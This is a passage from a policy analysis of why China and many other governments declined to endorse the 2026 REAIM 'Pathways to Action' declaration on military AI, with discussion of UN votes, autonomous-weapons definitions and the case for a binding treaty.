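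The usual explanation is that China objected to the Blueprint's language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. This explanation comes from Just Security, not from a Chinese official, but it is plausible. The Blueprint's clause also covered the information behind a launch order, such as missile warnings. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, said that China was improving the early warning, command and control, and rapid response of its nuclear forces. Beijing may not have wanted other governments to set conditions on that work.

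The government also objected more generally in the white paper that no measure to reduce nuclear risks can apply to every nuclear-armed state, because their forces and policies differ so much. It said it was hypocritical to provoke confrontation while calling for lower risks, and asked nuclear states to give up policies of striking first, as China says it has. Human control would not rule out a first strike, because a human can order one.

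On 16 November 2024, about two months after the Seoul summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi therefore did not object to the basic principle, but the Lima statement covered only the decision, while the Blueprint's clause also covered the information behind it. China had also agreed the Lima statement directly with another nuclear power, whereas South Korea and its co-hosts had led the work on the Blueprint. Either difference might explain why China accepted one text and not the other.

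After the Lima statement, the United States and China were still divided over how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons, according to the September 2026 report *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026).

China declined to endorse "Pathways to Action" even though the text does not mention nuclear weapons, so the nuclear wording cannot be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, because the endorsers also asked states to promote the Blueprint. By joining them, China would have lent some support to the nuclear clause it had refused in 2024. No Chinese official seems to have raised this point in public.

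### What Li Chijiang said in A Coruña

Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation in A Coruña, had the same rank as Ma. The arms control department published a summary of Li's remarks, and the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs included an English translation in its article *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Li presented China's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". He called on all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", obey international humanitarian law and keep the relevant weapon systems under human control at all times. He wanted the UN to play "its due role" and rules to be based on broad consensus.

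He also proposed "tiered and categorized management", which means sorting systems by type and risk and controlling the dangerous ones more strictly. For example, an army might need only a brief check to approve software that predicts engine faults, but spend months testing software that identifies targets.

Most of this is compatible with the declaration that China declined.

| Subject | Li's statement | Pathways to Action |
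|---|---|---|
| Law | Comply with international humanitarian law | Comply with applicable international law, including humanitarian and human rights law |
| Human role | Keep relevant weapon systems under human control at all times | Let human involvement depend on context; decision support should not replace judgement |
| Risk | Manage systems by tier and category | Test systems in proportion to expected benefits and risks |
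| Military advantage | Stop seeking absolute advantage | No equivalent |
| Openness | Keep policy transparent | Share information on policy and consider visits, where national security allows |
| Forum | The UN, with broad consensus | REAIM, alongside UN work |

Li's wording on human control is stricter than the declaration's. Some campaigners thought the declaration was too weak, but in the published summary Li did not give that as a reason for China's refusal to endorse it.

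Openness may have been a bigger problem. The government argued in the white paper that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" was the most useful kind. If it takes the same view of military AI, it would be willing to publish a policy paper but reluctant to show foreign officers a test range. But the declaration lets each government decide whether to allow such visits, so this would have been a weak reason not to endorse it.

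Li's remarks are limited as evidence because he did not write them for this declaration and could have given much the same speech if its text had been quite different. His five main points match, in the same order, the five principles in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper that China had submitted to the UN the previous April.

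### The official line since 2021

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the members of the CCW. Its arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented the paper and said that countries, "especially great powers", should show restraint in developing AI weapons. According to the South China Morning Post, he opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. China later said the paper covered eight subjects, including strategic security, law, research and risk management.

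Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is mostly about civilian AI, but it includes a call for all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible with military AI. A month later, a journalist asked China's Ministry of National Defense about reports that China and the United States might limit the unsupervised military use of AI. Spokesman Wu Qian said China wanted to prevent the misuse of AI weapons and keep them under human control, according to the ministry's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023).

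In its April 2025 submission, China added practical proposals, such as testing according to risk level, staff training and national laws. It also said that countries should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage, but that they may go on "enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities". China did not define either term, so a country that is behind can accuse the leader of seeking absolute advantage while describing its own programme as legitimate defence.

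In the white paper of November 2025, published ten weeks before the summit, the government declared that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and supported a "universally inclusive" mechanism for governing military AI. It also said that exclusive rules and codes of conduct written by blocs of countries cannot replace norms that everyone accepts, and that nobody should use them as an excuse for sanctions. This last passage is the nearest thing to an official reason for refusing to endorse the declaration, though it does not mention REAIM and also covers outer space and cyberspace.

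Officials repeated the main points throughout 2026:

- In March the defence ministry's Jiang Bin answered a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted use of their AI. He said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026).
- In June the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the UN's informal meeting on military AI that its use was an irreversible trend. He called for human control and a framework in which every country takes part, as summarised in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).
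- In July Xi said in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. He also opposed stretching the concept of national security, according to CCTV News' *时政新闻眼丨人工智能如何发展治理，习近平在这场大会上给出“中国答案* (2026).
- In September Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that humans must always keep the power of final decision and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) also reported his criticism of exclusive "small circles" in technology.

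Fu's "final decision" is a weaker requirement than control of the weapon. An officer who approves an attack by fifty drones has made a final decision, but may be unable to stop any of them afterwards. Chinese officials use both phrases without explaining how they relate. They also usually speak of "relevant" weapon systems, but neither the UN submission nor the white paper specifies which ones.

### Jin Liang's explanation

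The most detailed Chinese explanation of the refusal is by Jin Liang, a writer for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee. His article is commentary, not a government statement. Because the committee owns the paper, he is unlikely to have strayed far from official thinking, but he may have been guessing about the decision. Geopolitechs summarised his argument in English.

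Jin's first complaint was that phrases such as "responsible use" are vague. The criticism is fair, but China endorsed the Call to Action, which was even vaguer. "Pathways to Action" contains more practical detail than either earlier document, so vagueness does not explain why China changed its position.

He also argued that the framework could lock in the lead of Western countries and limit the technological independence of developing ones. This could happen if governments turned voluntary standards into conditions for trade. For example, if a group of rich countries decided that only armies with approved test centres were "responsible" and refused to sell advanced chips to the rest, countries that already had such centres would keep their lead. The white paper's warning about sanctions reflects much the same fear, which is understandable given American restrictions on chip exports to China.

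The declaration gives this fear little support. It contains no trade restrictions, and it omits the Blueprint's phrase about "irresponsible actors", which would have been a better basis for them. Ghana, Kenya, Senegal and Pakistan all endorsed the declaration. Pakistan's endorsement is particularly awkward for Jin's argument, because in July 2026 the country also became one of the 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

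Jin wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop it without unreasonable constraints. He also thought the declaration was incomplete and had too little binding force to be worth signing. A text that binds nobody can hardly constrain China, so the two objections are consistent only if China expects voluntary rules to become binding later, which the United States also worried about. That expectation would have given China a reason to help write the rules.

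Jin's remaining objection was that compliance would be hard to verify. Governments cannot easily check what software runs inside a rival's drone, and a rival could secretly break the rules while benefiting from everyone else's restraint. The objection has some merit, because the declaration provides for no inspections. China did not propose any either in its 2025 submission or in the white paper's section on military AI.

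China does accept inspections under other agreements. By the end of 2024, international inspectors had visited Chinese sites 701 times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including 508 visits to civilian industrial sites, according to the white paper. The convention is binding and almost every country belongs to it, and China's record suggests that Beijing can tolerate intrusive checks when the rules also apply to its rivals. However, a drone's software is harder to check than a chemical sample because an army can replace the software after inspectors leave.

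### Where China would rather negotiate

A preference for other forums explains China's decision not to endorse better than any objection to the declaration's wording. The UN General Assembly had no separate agenda item on military AI when China endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023, but it has had one since late 2024. Every state can take part there, and China has more diplomatic support there than at summits hosted by the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which are all American allies.

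RSIS researchers rejected a similar explanation for the general fall in support for REAIM as misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored the UN resolutions themselves and meant them to complement the summits. Their objection is a good one for most countries, but China need not see the two forums as the sponsors do, and its officials have asked for a central UN role in nearly every statement since 2025.

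Chinese suspicion of Western rule-making predates both refusals. Zhu and Su (2023) discussed the Hague summit in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a paper from Tsinghua University's security centre, and argued that the United States and Europe were using "soft rules" to build an advantage for themselves. China had just endorsed one of those rules, so suspicion alone was evidently not enough to stop it, at least while the text was general and no UN alternative existed.

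The American refusal also made China's decision easier in 2026. It cannot explain why China declined in Seoul in 2024, when China was the only one of the two superpowers to do so. But in A Coruña the United States could not claim to be the more responsible power if China declined, so China had less to gain from endorsing again.

China has been willing to discuss similar measures directly with Washington. In September 2026 Xi visited the White House, where he urged that AI stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The declaration, which both had declined to endorse seven months earlier, also includes crisis communication.

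In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is an American account of a private conversation, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching on the system. Still, the agreement covers more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

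The next REAIM summit will provide better evidence on how much the hosts matter, because its host, Kenya, is not part of the Western bloc that Chinese officials complain about. If China also declines to endorse a modest text in Nairobi, the refusal will be harder to attribute to Western authorship.

### Intelligentization

China calls the introduction of AI throughout its armed forces "intelligentization". Chinese military writers treat it as the third stage of modernisation. In the first, mechanisation, armies acquired engines, tanks and aircraft. In the second, informatisation, they connected their units with sensors and networks. In the third, software interprets the information and machines act on more of it on their own. The white paper's official English version uses the term "military intelligence" for this, which readers may mistake for spying.

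Li told the summit that China would continue with intelligentization, and the government sees no contradiction between this and its promise to stay out of an arms race. It says it follows its own defence needs and global military trends. This distinction is rather weak, since the United States does much to set those trends and a country that develops a weapon because its rival has one is taking part in an arms race.

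Public information about China's military AI programmes comes mainly from purchasing records, patents, research papers and parades. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies published in 2020. They estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included maintenance software, autonomous vehicles and target recognition.

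More recent evidence is consistent with this. In October 2025 Reuters reported on tenders and patents for drones that could recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. It also described a military vehicle made by state-owned Norinco that used an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. China's armed forces had displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing the previous month.

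These sources show what China wants to build more clearly than how it would use those systems. A patented design may never become a weapon, and an officer may still have to order an attack by a drone that can attack by itself. The main weakness in China's claim to keep its policy transparent is that it does not appear to have published an equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot check which decisions its officers must make themselves.

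There is some evidence that Chinese experts take the risks seriously. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, studied 64 Chinese-language journal articles on the subject. Many of the writers doubted that the armed forces had good enough data and networks, or that commanders could trust AI systems in combat. These doubts give China reasons for testing and human control that don't depend on any international text, but the doubts may disappear as the technology improves.

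### What China would ban

China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would not have covered their development or production. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on China's military, pointed out that the Chinese air force announced a competition for autonomous drone swarms at about the same time. She described China's position as strategic ambiguity.

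The definition narrowed the proposal further. In a paper to the CCW that year, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

1. They are lethal.
2. They work without human intervention throughout the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. They learn by themselves and may develop beyond what people expect.

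Few armies would want a weapon that met the definition. Existing law forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a weapon with the fourth characteristic would be unlawful without a new ban. A drone that searched an area for tanks and attacked them without human approval would fall outside the definition if its operator could call it back. Critics conclude that China can support a ban in public without giving up anything it plans to build.

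Defenders can point out that a narrow ban is easier to agree on, and that states could widen it later. In 2022 China also submitted a paper that separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which had the same five characteristics, from "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons had to remain under human control, comply with humanitarian law and allow people to suspend them at any time. If China applied those conditions to its own forces, they would be a serious restriction, stricter than anything in the A Coruña declaration.

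Many weapons fit neither of China's categories. If a drone loses its radio link to jamming and completes its attack on a particular type of vehicle, it is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. But it is not unacceptable either, because it does not kill indiscriminately or teach itself new behaviour. Ukraine and Russia already use AI to guide drones in the last phase of flight because of jamming. China has not yet had to choose a category for such drones. The CCW's November 2026 conference agreed only on further talks and left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

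## Why other states held back

Fifty of the 85 governments in A Coruña had not endorsed "Pathways to Action" when the summit closed, and about 40 had still not done so by July. Apart from the United States and China, these governments attracted little attention, and most gave no public reason for holding back. Poland, Estonia, Israel and Brazil, for example, do not appear to have published one.

The closest thing to first-hand evidence is Afina's summary of the 2025 regional consultations, where officials explained why their governments had or had not endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts. Afina did not say which countries held each view. The last meeting took place eight weeks before the summit, so the officials were not discussing the final A Coruña text.

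Her summary and UN voting records suggest that the main causes were a preference for working through the UN and slow or unfinished policymaking at home. The more detailed text probably also reduced support somewhat. Fear of Washington probably influenced a few governments but fits the overall pattern poorly, and the summit's delay explains the least.

### Relations with Washington

On 17 January 2026, less than three weeks before the summit, Trump threatened eight European countries (Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain) with tariffs in a dispute over Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory that he wanted the United States to buy. The tariff was to start at 10% on 1 February (Taha, 2026, *Trump to impose tariffs on European nations over Greenland*), rise to 25% in June and last until the United States had bought the island (Axios, 2026, *Trump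 announces tariffs on 8 NATO allies*). Trump reminded the eight that the United States had given them "maximum protection" for decades. Their leaders condemned the threat in a joint statement the next day (Marx, 2026, *European leaders warn Trump’s Greenland tariffs threaten ‘dangerous downward spiral’*).

The remark about protection would have worried governments further east. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they rely on American troops and nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A Polish minister might reasonably have decided that signing a voluntary text on AI was not worth even a small risk of annoying the White House.

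Delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about future transatlantic ties had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements of any kind. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argued that governments unsure where they will stand with the United States find it difficult to sign principles that a great power might oppose. This reluctance would not require American pressure, and neither article reports that American diplomats asked other countries not to sign.

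The pattern of endorsements gives this explanation some support. Seven NATO members endorsed in 2023 and dropped out in 2026, as the United States did. But the eight countries that Trump had threatened all endorsed in 2026, as they had in 2023. So did Ukraine, which relied on American intelligence in its war with Russia.

Support also fell much more outside NATO than inside it. Of the 28 current NATO members besides the United States that endorsed the Call to Action, seven did not endorse "Pathways to Action", compared with 16 of the 28 endorsers outside NATO. Kuwait and Qatar, which host American forces, may have considered Washington's position, but a quarrel between the United States and Europe is an unlikely reason for Mongolia or Zimbabwe to hold back.

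UN votes provide another test of the explanation. In November 2025 the First Committee adopted its resolution on military AI by 163 votes to 5, with the United States against. According to the United Nations roll call, the seven NATO members that dropped out of REAIM three months later (Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia) all voted for it. They had been willing to disagree with Washington about military AI, at least before the Greenland threat and alongside more than 150 other states. Their disagreement would probably have been more conspicuous on a list of 35.

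### Front-line states and the mine ban

Some eastern European governments were cautious about rules on military AI before Trump returned to office. Poland, the three Baltic states, Romania and Ukraine were among the 15 countries that abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in December 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The United States neither abstained nor voted against, so these six governments were more cautious than Washington.

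A year later the United States voted against a similar resolution. Of the six, only Poland abstained again, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. If the Baltic states had been following Washington, they should have become more hostile to such resolutions, but they became less so.

Fear of Russia is another possible explanation, but the countries that share it were divided over "Pathways to Action". A government that expects an attack by a larger army may want to keep all its military options, including autonomous drones. In December 2025 eight countries met in Helsinki and called Russia the "most significant, direct and long-term threat" to their security, according to TRT World's *Eastern EU states pledge closer defence cooperation against Russia* (2025). Seven of them repeated the judgement in the Swedish government's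 *Gdańsk Declaration* (2026). Of the eight, Finland, Sweden, Romania and Bulgaria endorsed "Pathways to Action", and Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not.

The split looks a little different among the Bucharest Nine, a group of NATO's eastern members. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) sorted the nine by their view of Russia. Poland, Romania and the Baltic states unequivocally regarded it as the main threat, and of these five only Romania endorsed. Bulgaria, Czechia and Slovakia were more ambivalent, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán was favourable towards Russia. Three of these four endorsed. This fits the idea that fear of Russia discouraged endorsement, but the group is tiny, and adding Finland, Sweden and Norway would weaken the pattern considerably.

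Front-line states have given up at least one other military restraint. In 2025 Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland moved to leave the treaty that bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Mines are a cheap way to slow an invasion along a land border, but they can kill civilians for decades afterwards. Four of the five then stayed off the REAIM list.

Finland did not hold back, which is consistent with its withdrawal from the mine treaty. That treaty prohibits a weapon Finland wants to be able to use, while the A Coruña declaration prohibits nothing. The other four states have not rejected arms control in general either. In the same First Committee session, Poland was the main sponsor of the resolution on carrying out the chemical weapons ban, and the Baltic states co-sponsored one on transparency in armaments. The withdrawals therefore show that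 these governments will leave a treaty when they think it weakens their defences, but they are not good evidence that the governments saw the declaration in the same way. Poland is the most likely of the four to have seen it that way, because it abstained in the votes on autonomous weapons in both years.

### A more detailed text

Afina told Waldersee that more concrete policies made some governments uneasy. According to her summary of the consultations, some participants wanted the 2026 document to stay "relatively high-level", while others thought that only a detailed text could help them write national policy. Spain and its co-hosts chose more detail, which gave the first group some reason to hesitate.

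Governments were still signing joint statements on AI in February 2026. About two weeks after the A Coruña summit, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi calling for secure and trustworthy AI. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). A more demanding text drew far fewer supporters in September, when the leaders of only 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The comparison with A Coruña is rough, because neither text was about military AI and the organisers of the September call may not have invited every country.

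Some governments had found the earlier REAIM texts too weak, a problem that more detail does not necessarily fix. During the consultations, Latin American and Caribbean states asked for more emphasis on preventing harm, and several objected to listing greater lethality among the "opportunities" of responsible AI. Other participants wanted the documents to specify which forms of human involvement are acceptable for each use, and asked whether pressing a button should count. "Pathways to Action" does not answer that question.

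Some states at the consultations argued nearly the opposite, that failing to adopt AI in modern warfare is irresponsible, provided that armed forces obey the law. Praising faster targeting in the text to satisfy these states would probably lose the support of the Latin Americans. Afina described the disagreement as fundamental, and better drafting seems unlikely to resolve it.

The nuclear clause in the Seoul Blueprint caused a similar problem. Several Latin American states disliked it because they feared it would legitimise weapons they want to abolish. China, a nuclear power, seems to have disliked it for different reasons. The 2026 text omits the clause, yet only three Latin American governments (Chile, Ecuador and Panama) endorsed the text, the same number as in 2023.

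African participants were most concerned about armed groups, gangs and insurgents acquiring AI, and had welcomed the attention that earlier REAIM documents gave to this danger. The A Coruña Declaration dropped the Blueprint's warning about "irresponsible actors", but this had no visible effect on the number of African endorsements. Four African countries endorsed in 2026, the same number as in 2023.

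In West Asia and the Middle East, some participants saw a conflict between openness and national security. The declaration recommends sharing information on military policies, so this concern could help explain why Arab support fell. Six Arab members of the UN endorsed in 2023 but not in 2026: Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar, Tunisia and Yemen. All six abstained in November 2025 on the resolution on transparency in armaments. However, Morocco and Kenya also abstained, and both endorsed the declaration.

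### A preference for the UN

Many governments would rather negotiate about military AI at the UN. RSIS objects that REAIM's own founders sponsored the UN resolutions. That fairly reflects the sponsors' intentions, but other governments may still see the two forums as rivals.

According to Afina, a significant number of states in every region said in consultations that they doubted a forum outside the UN could last as a place for governments to deliberate, and several wanted all formal negotiations to stay inside the UN. They said that the UN has clear rules of procedure and includes everyone, while the hosts of REAIM decide whom to invite and write the first draft. Some participants regarded REAIM as led by the West and worried about double standards. Others lacked the staff and money to follow both processes.

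The timing also fits this explanation. The UN began its separate work on military AI only after the Seoul summit, so governments that endorsed the Blueprint did not yet have that alternative.

Their UN votes show that few of these governments had lost interest in military AI. Of the 24 that endorsed in 2023 but not in 2026, 21 voted for the UN's military AI resolution in November 2025. The United States voted against it, Rwanda did not take part, and Palestine has no vote. All 45 endorsers of "Pathways to Action" also voted for the resolution, so a government could clearly support both the UN process and REAIM.

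Some governments attended the A Coruña summit but did not endorse the declaration. Reluctance to make political commitments outside the UN explains this more convincingly than a shortage of staff, which would better explain skipping the summit. These governments had already sent people, and adding their names to the list would have taken little work.

Brazil may have held back because it preferred to work on disarmament at the UN. It voted for the military AI resolution there, and in the same weeks it led a resolution with Indonesia, New Zealand and South Africa on keeping the southern hemisphere free of nuclear weapons. None of the four endorsed the REAIM declaration. They were all evidently willing to work on disarmament at the UN, though this does not prove that they withheld their endorsement for that reason.

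India's motives are less clear. It voted for the resolution on military AI in 2025 but had abstained on autonomous weapons the year before. SuperKalam's *Military AI and urgency of guardrails*, a study aid for Indian examinations, linked its refusal in A Coruña to worries about national security and about holding back technology. Both worries are plausible for a country with two nuclear-armed neighbours, but a study aid is weak evidence of government policy. Israel voted against the military AI resolution, so a preference for the UN cannot explain its position.

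### The delay from 2025

RSIS thought REAIM lost momentum when the summit was delayed from 2025. Afina's summary suggests this could have happened because officials change jobs, their successors know less about earlier commitments, and REAIM has no permanent office to remind them.

The wait before the A Coruña summit was not unusually long. It came about 17 months after the Seoul summit, whereas nearly 19 months passed between the summits in The Hague and Seoul, and endorsements still rose over that longer gap. International work on the subject also expanded between Seoul and A Coruña. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin wrote in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that global efforts to deal with AI's effects on peace and security grew "in breadth and depth" during 2025.

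The delay may also have mattered because a summit in September 2025 would have come before the Greenland tariffs and the US vote against the UN resolution. Governments would have decided at a somewhat calmer time, although Trump was already in office.

### Slow approval at home

At least some of the ten governments that joined after the summit were probably waiting for approval at home, though others may have waited to see who else joined.

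Officials at the consultations said approval can stall because several ministries may have to agree, and in some countries none of them is clearly responsible for military AI. Organisers had sometimes separately invited different ministries of the same government, which caused arguments between them. A few governments said they first saw the text of the Seoul Blueprint at the summit. Ministers in A Coruña were due to settle the wording only on the closing day, so a delegation that needed its cabinet's consent could hardly have obtained it in time.

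Many governments without a national policy on military AI believed they needed one before they could endorse an international text, and some were still writing theirs. Endorsing a text without a national policy is harder when the text is more detailed. An official can accept a general promise to obey the law without consulting procurement staff, but a recommendation to keep audit trails and link each system to tested uses raises questions that only the defence ministry can answer.

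Slow approval accounts for at most ten of the 50 governments missing from the first list. It also cannot by itself explain why support fell after Seoul, where officials faced similar procedures and 61 governments endorsed straight away. But it is the easiest obstacle for a host to reduce. Participants asked for early drafts and enough time to clear the final version. Kenya could provide both by circulating its text several weeks before the Nairobi summit.

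## The case that a declaration is not enough

About 100 countries supported legally binding rules on autonomous weapons at a CCW conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). That is more than twice as many as had endorsed "Pathways to Action". Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations before the conference. Four of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) had endorsed the declaration, and the other three (Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand) had not. The four evidently thought a voluntary text was worth having but not enough.

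In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to work towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). In August he had made a joint appeal with the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose president, Mirjana Spoljaric, also wanted a binding instrument (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The main campaign group is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

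### What a treaty would forbid

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want to ban only some of the weapons that select their own targets. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that attack people. It would allow others but limit their targets, how long and how widely they operate, and their use near civilians. Under such rules an army could not send a drone to search a town and kill anyone carrying a rifle. It might still use Israel's Harpy against enemy radar, but perhaps only for a set time over an area with few civilians.

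Stop Killer Robots' paper *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It criticizes the CCW's experts for not dealing with this question and warns that their growing focus on legal compliance may distract from human control.

The complaint makes sense if the objection to these weapons is partly moral. Even if software might one day identify enemy soldiers accurately enough to satisfy the law, many people would still object to a machine choosing whom to kill. Egypt's delegate took this view in 2023, telling the UN that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

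### The objections to a voluntary text

"Pathways to Action" prohibits nothing. An army could test the rifle-hunting drone thoroughly, train its crews, keep complete records and then use it, without clearly departing from any of the 21 recommendations. The army's lawyers would have to ask whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians. If their country had joined a treaty banning autonomous attacks on people, they would have to reject the drone however accurate it was.

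A voluntary text could also contain a prohibition. At UN talks in June 2026, delegates considered a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. REAIM's hosts have not tried anything similar, and they would probably lose some endorsers if they did.

Advocates of a treaty also object that nobody checks whether endorsers follow their own recommendations. A treaty might not solve this, because software is hard to inspect and Stop Killer Robots did not propose inspections in its August paper. But treaties also work in other ways. Governments usually have to write the rules into national law and military manuals. Other members can accuse them of breaking the law, not just of hypocrisy, and a soldier ordered to use a banned weapon has a legal reason to refuse.

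The last worry is that governments can use a voluntary text as a substitute for a treaty, by pointing to their endorsement when campaigners ask what they are doing. The Dutch government gave some grounds for this worry in 2023, when members of parliament asked about a ban and it defended REAIM's broader approach. But it then chaired the CCW's work on a possible instrument for three years. The worry also doesn't apply to the United States or Russia, which opposed binding rules in November without having endorsed the declaration.

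### Where the UN discusses military AI

The UN General Assembly discusses military AI as a whole and, separately, AI in nuclear command. Autonomous weapons are mainly a matter for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), although the Assembly passes a resolution on them every year. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so no single country can block one, but its resolutions on these subjects are recommendations. The CCW can produce binding law, but only if none of its 128 members objects.

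The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the two United Nations General Assembly resolutions on military AI as a whole. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report focused on areas other than autonomous weapons. In resolution 80/58 of December 2025, it arranged informal talks about that report. The Dutch delegate described the plan as step by step with no fixed endpoint, according to a United Nations transcript.

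The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reported that many participants thought faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths. Participants considered measures ranging from exchanging information to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Russia's delegate rejected anything binding. Participants did not agree on any measure, but most wanted to keep talking. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked governments to prepare options for the Assembly in the autumn.

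A binding ban on AI in targeting would go much further than the treaty on autonomous weapons that the CCW is discussing. It could cover Maven, which American forces used to help find targets in Iran between February and April 2026. The treaty would not cover Maven if an officer approved each target.

Mexico introduced the resolution on nuclear command, 80/23, in 2025. In it the Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, but the resolution is not binding and set up no new talks. According to the United Nations record, the nine countries that voted against it included France and Britain, which both endorsed "Pathways to Action" two months later.

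Ermert reported that Denise Garcia of GC REAIM called in A Coruña for a ban on AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. This would be stricter than a rule on human control, because it could forbid software that warns a president of incoming missiles, which a rule on human control might allow. No nuclear-armed state voted even for the resolution, and a treaty on launch decisions would do almost nothing without those states.

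The table gives the votes on all three subjects. The 2024 and 2025 figures are from the full Assembly, and the 2023 and 2026 figures are from its First Committee, which votes on each text first.

| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (First Committee) | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Abstained | Against |
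| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 (First Committee) | 163 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Military AI, 2024 (79/239) | 159 | 2 | 5 | For | For | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |

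The 2026 total comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, an undated page that was online by 30 October 2026. The page almost certainly refers to the 2026 vote, because the committee's totals in the three previous years were 164, 161 and 156. The 2025 total is from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It is unclear how the three powers voted in 2026, or whether the committee also voted on the other two subjects.

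Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed since 2023, but the United States moved from voting for them to voting against. China has supported general discussion of military AI but abstained on more specific texts. None of the 45 endorsers of "Pathways to Action" voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Türkiye abstained. This is some evidence that REAIM does not turn governments against a treaty. But the 2025 resolution only asked the CCW to finish its preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations", so a government could vote for it and still oppose a treaty.

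### How consensus worked in Geneva

Human Rights Watch wrote in January 2024 that a handful of military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations. In November 2023 the CCW's members had compromised by telling their group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore draft provisions for a treaty even though the members had not agreed that there would be one.

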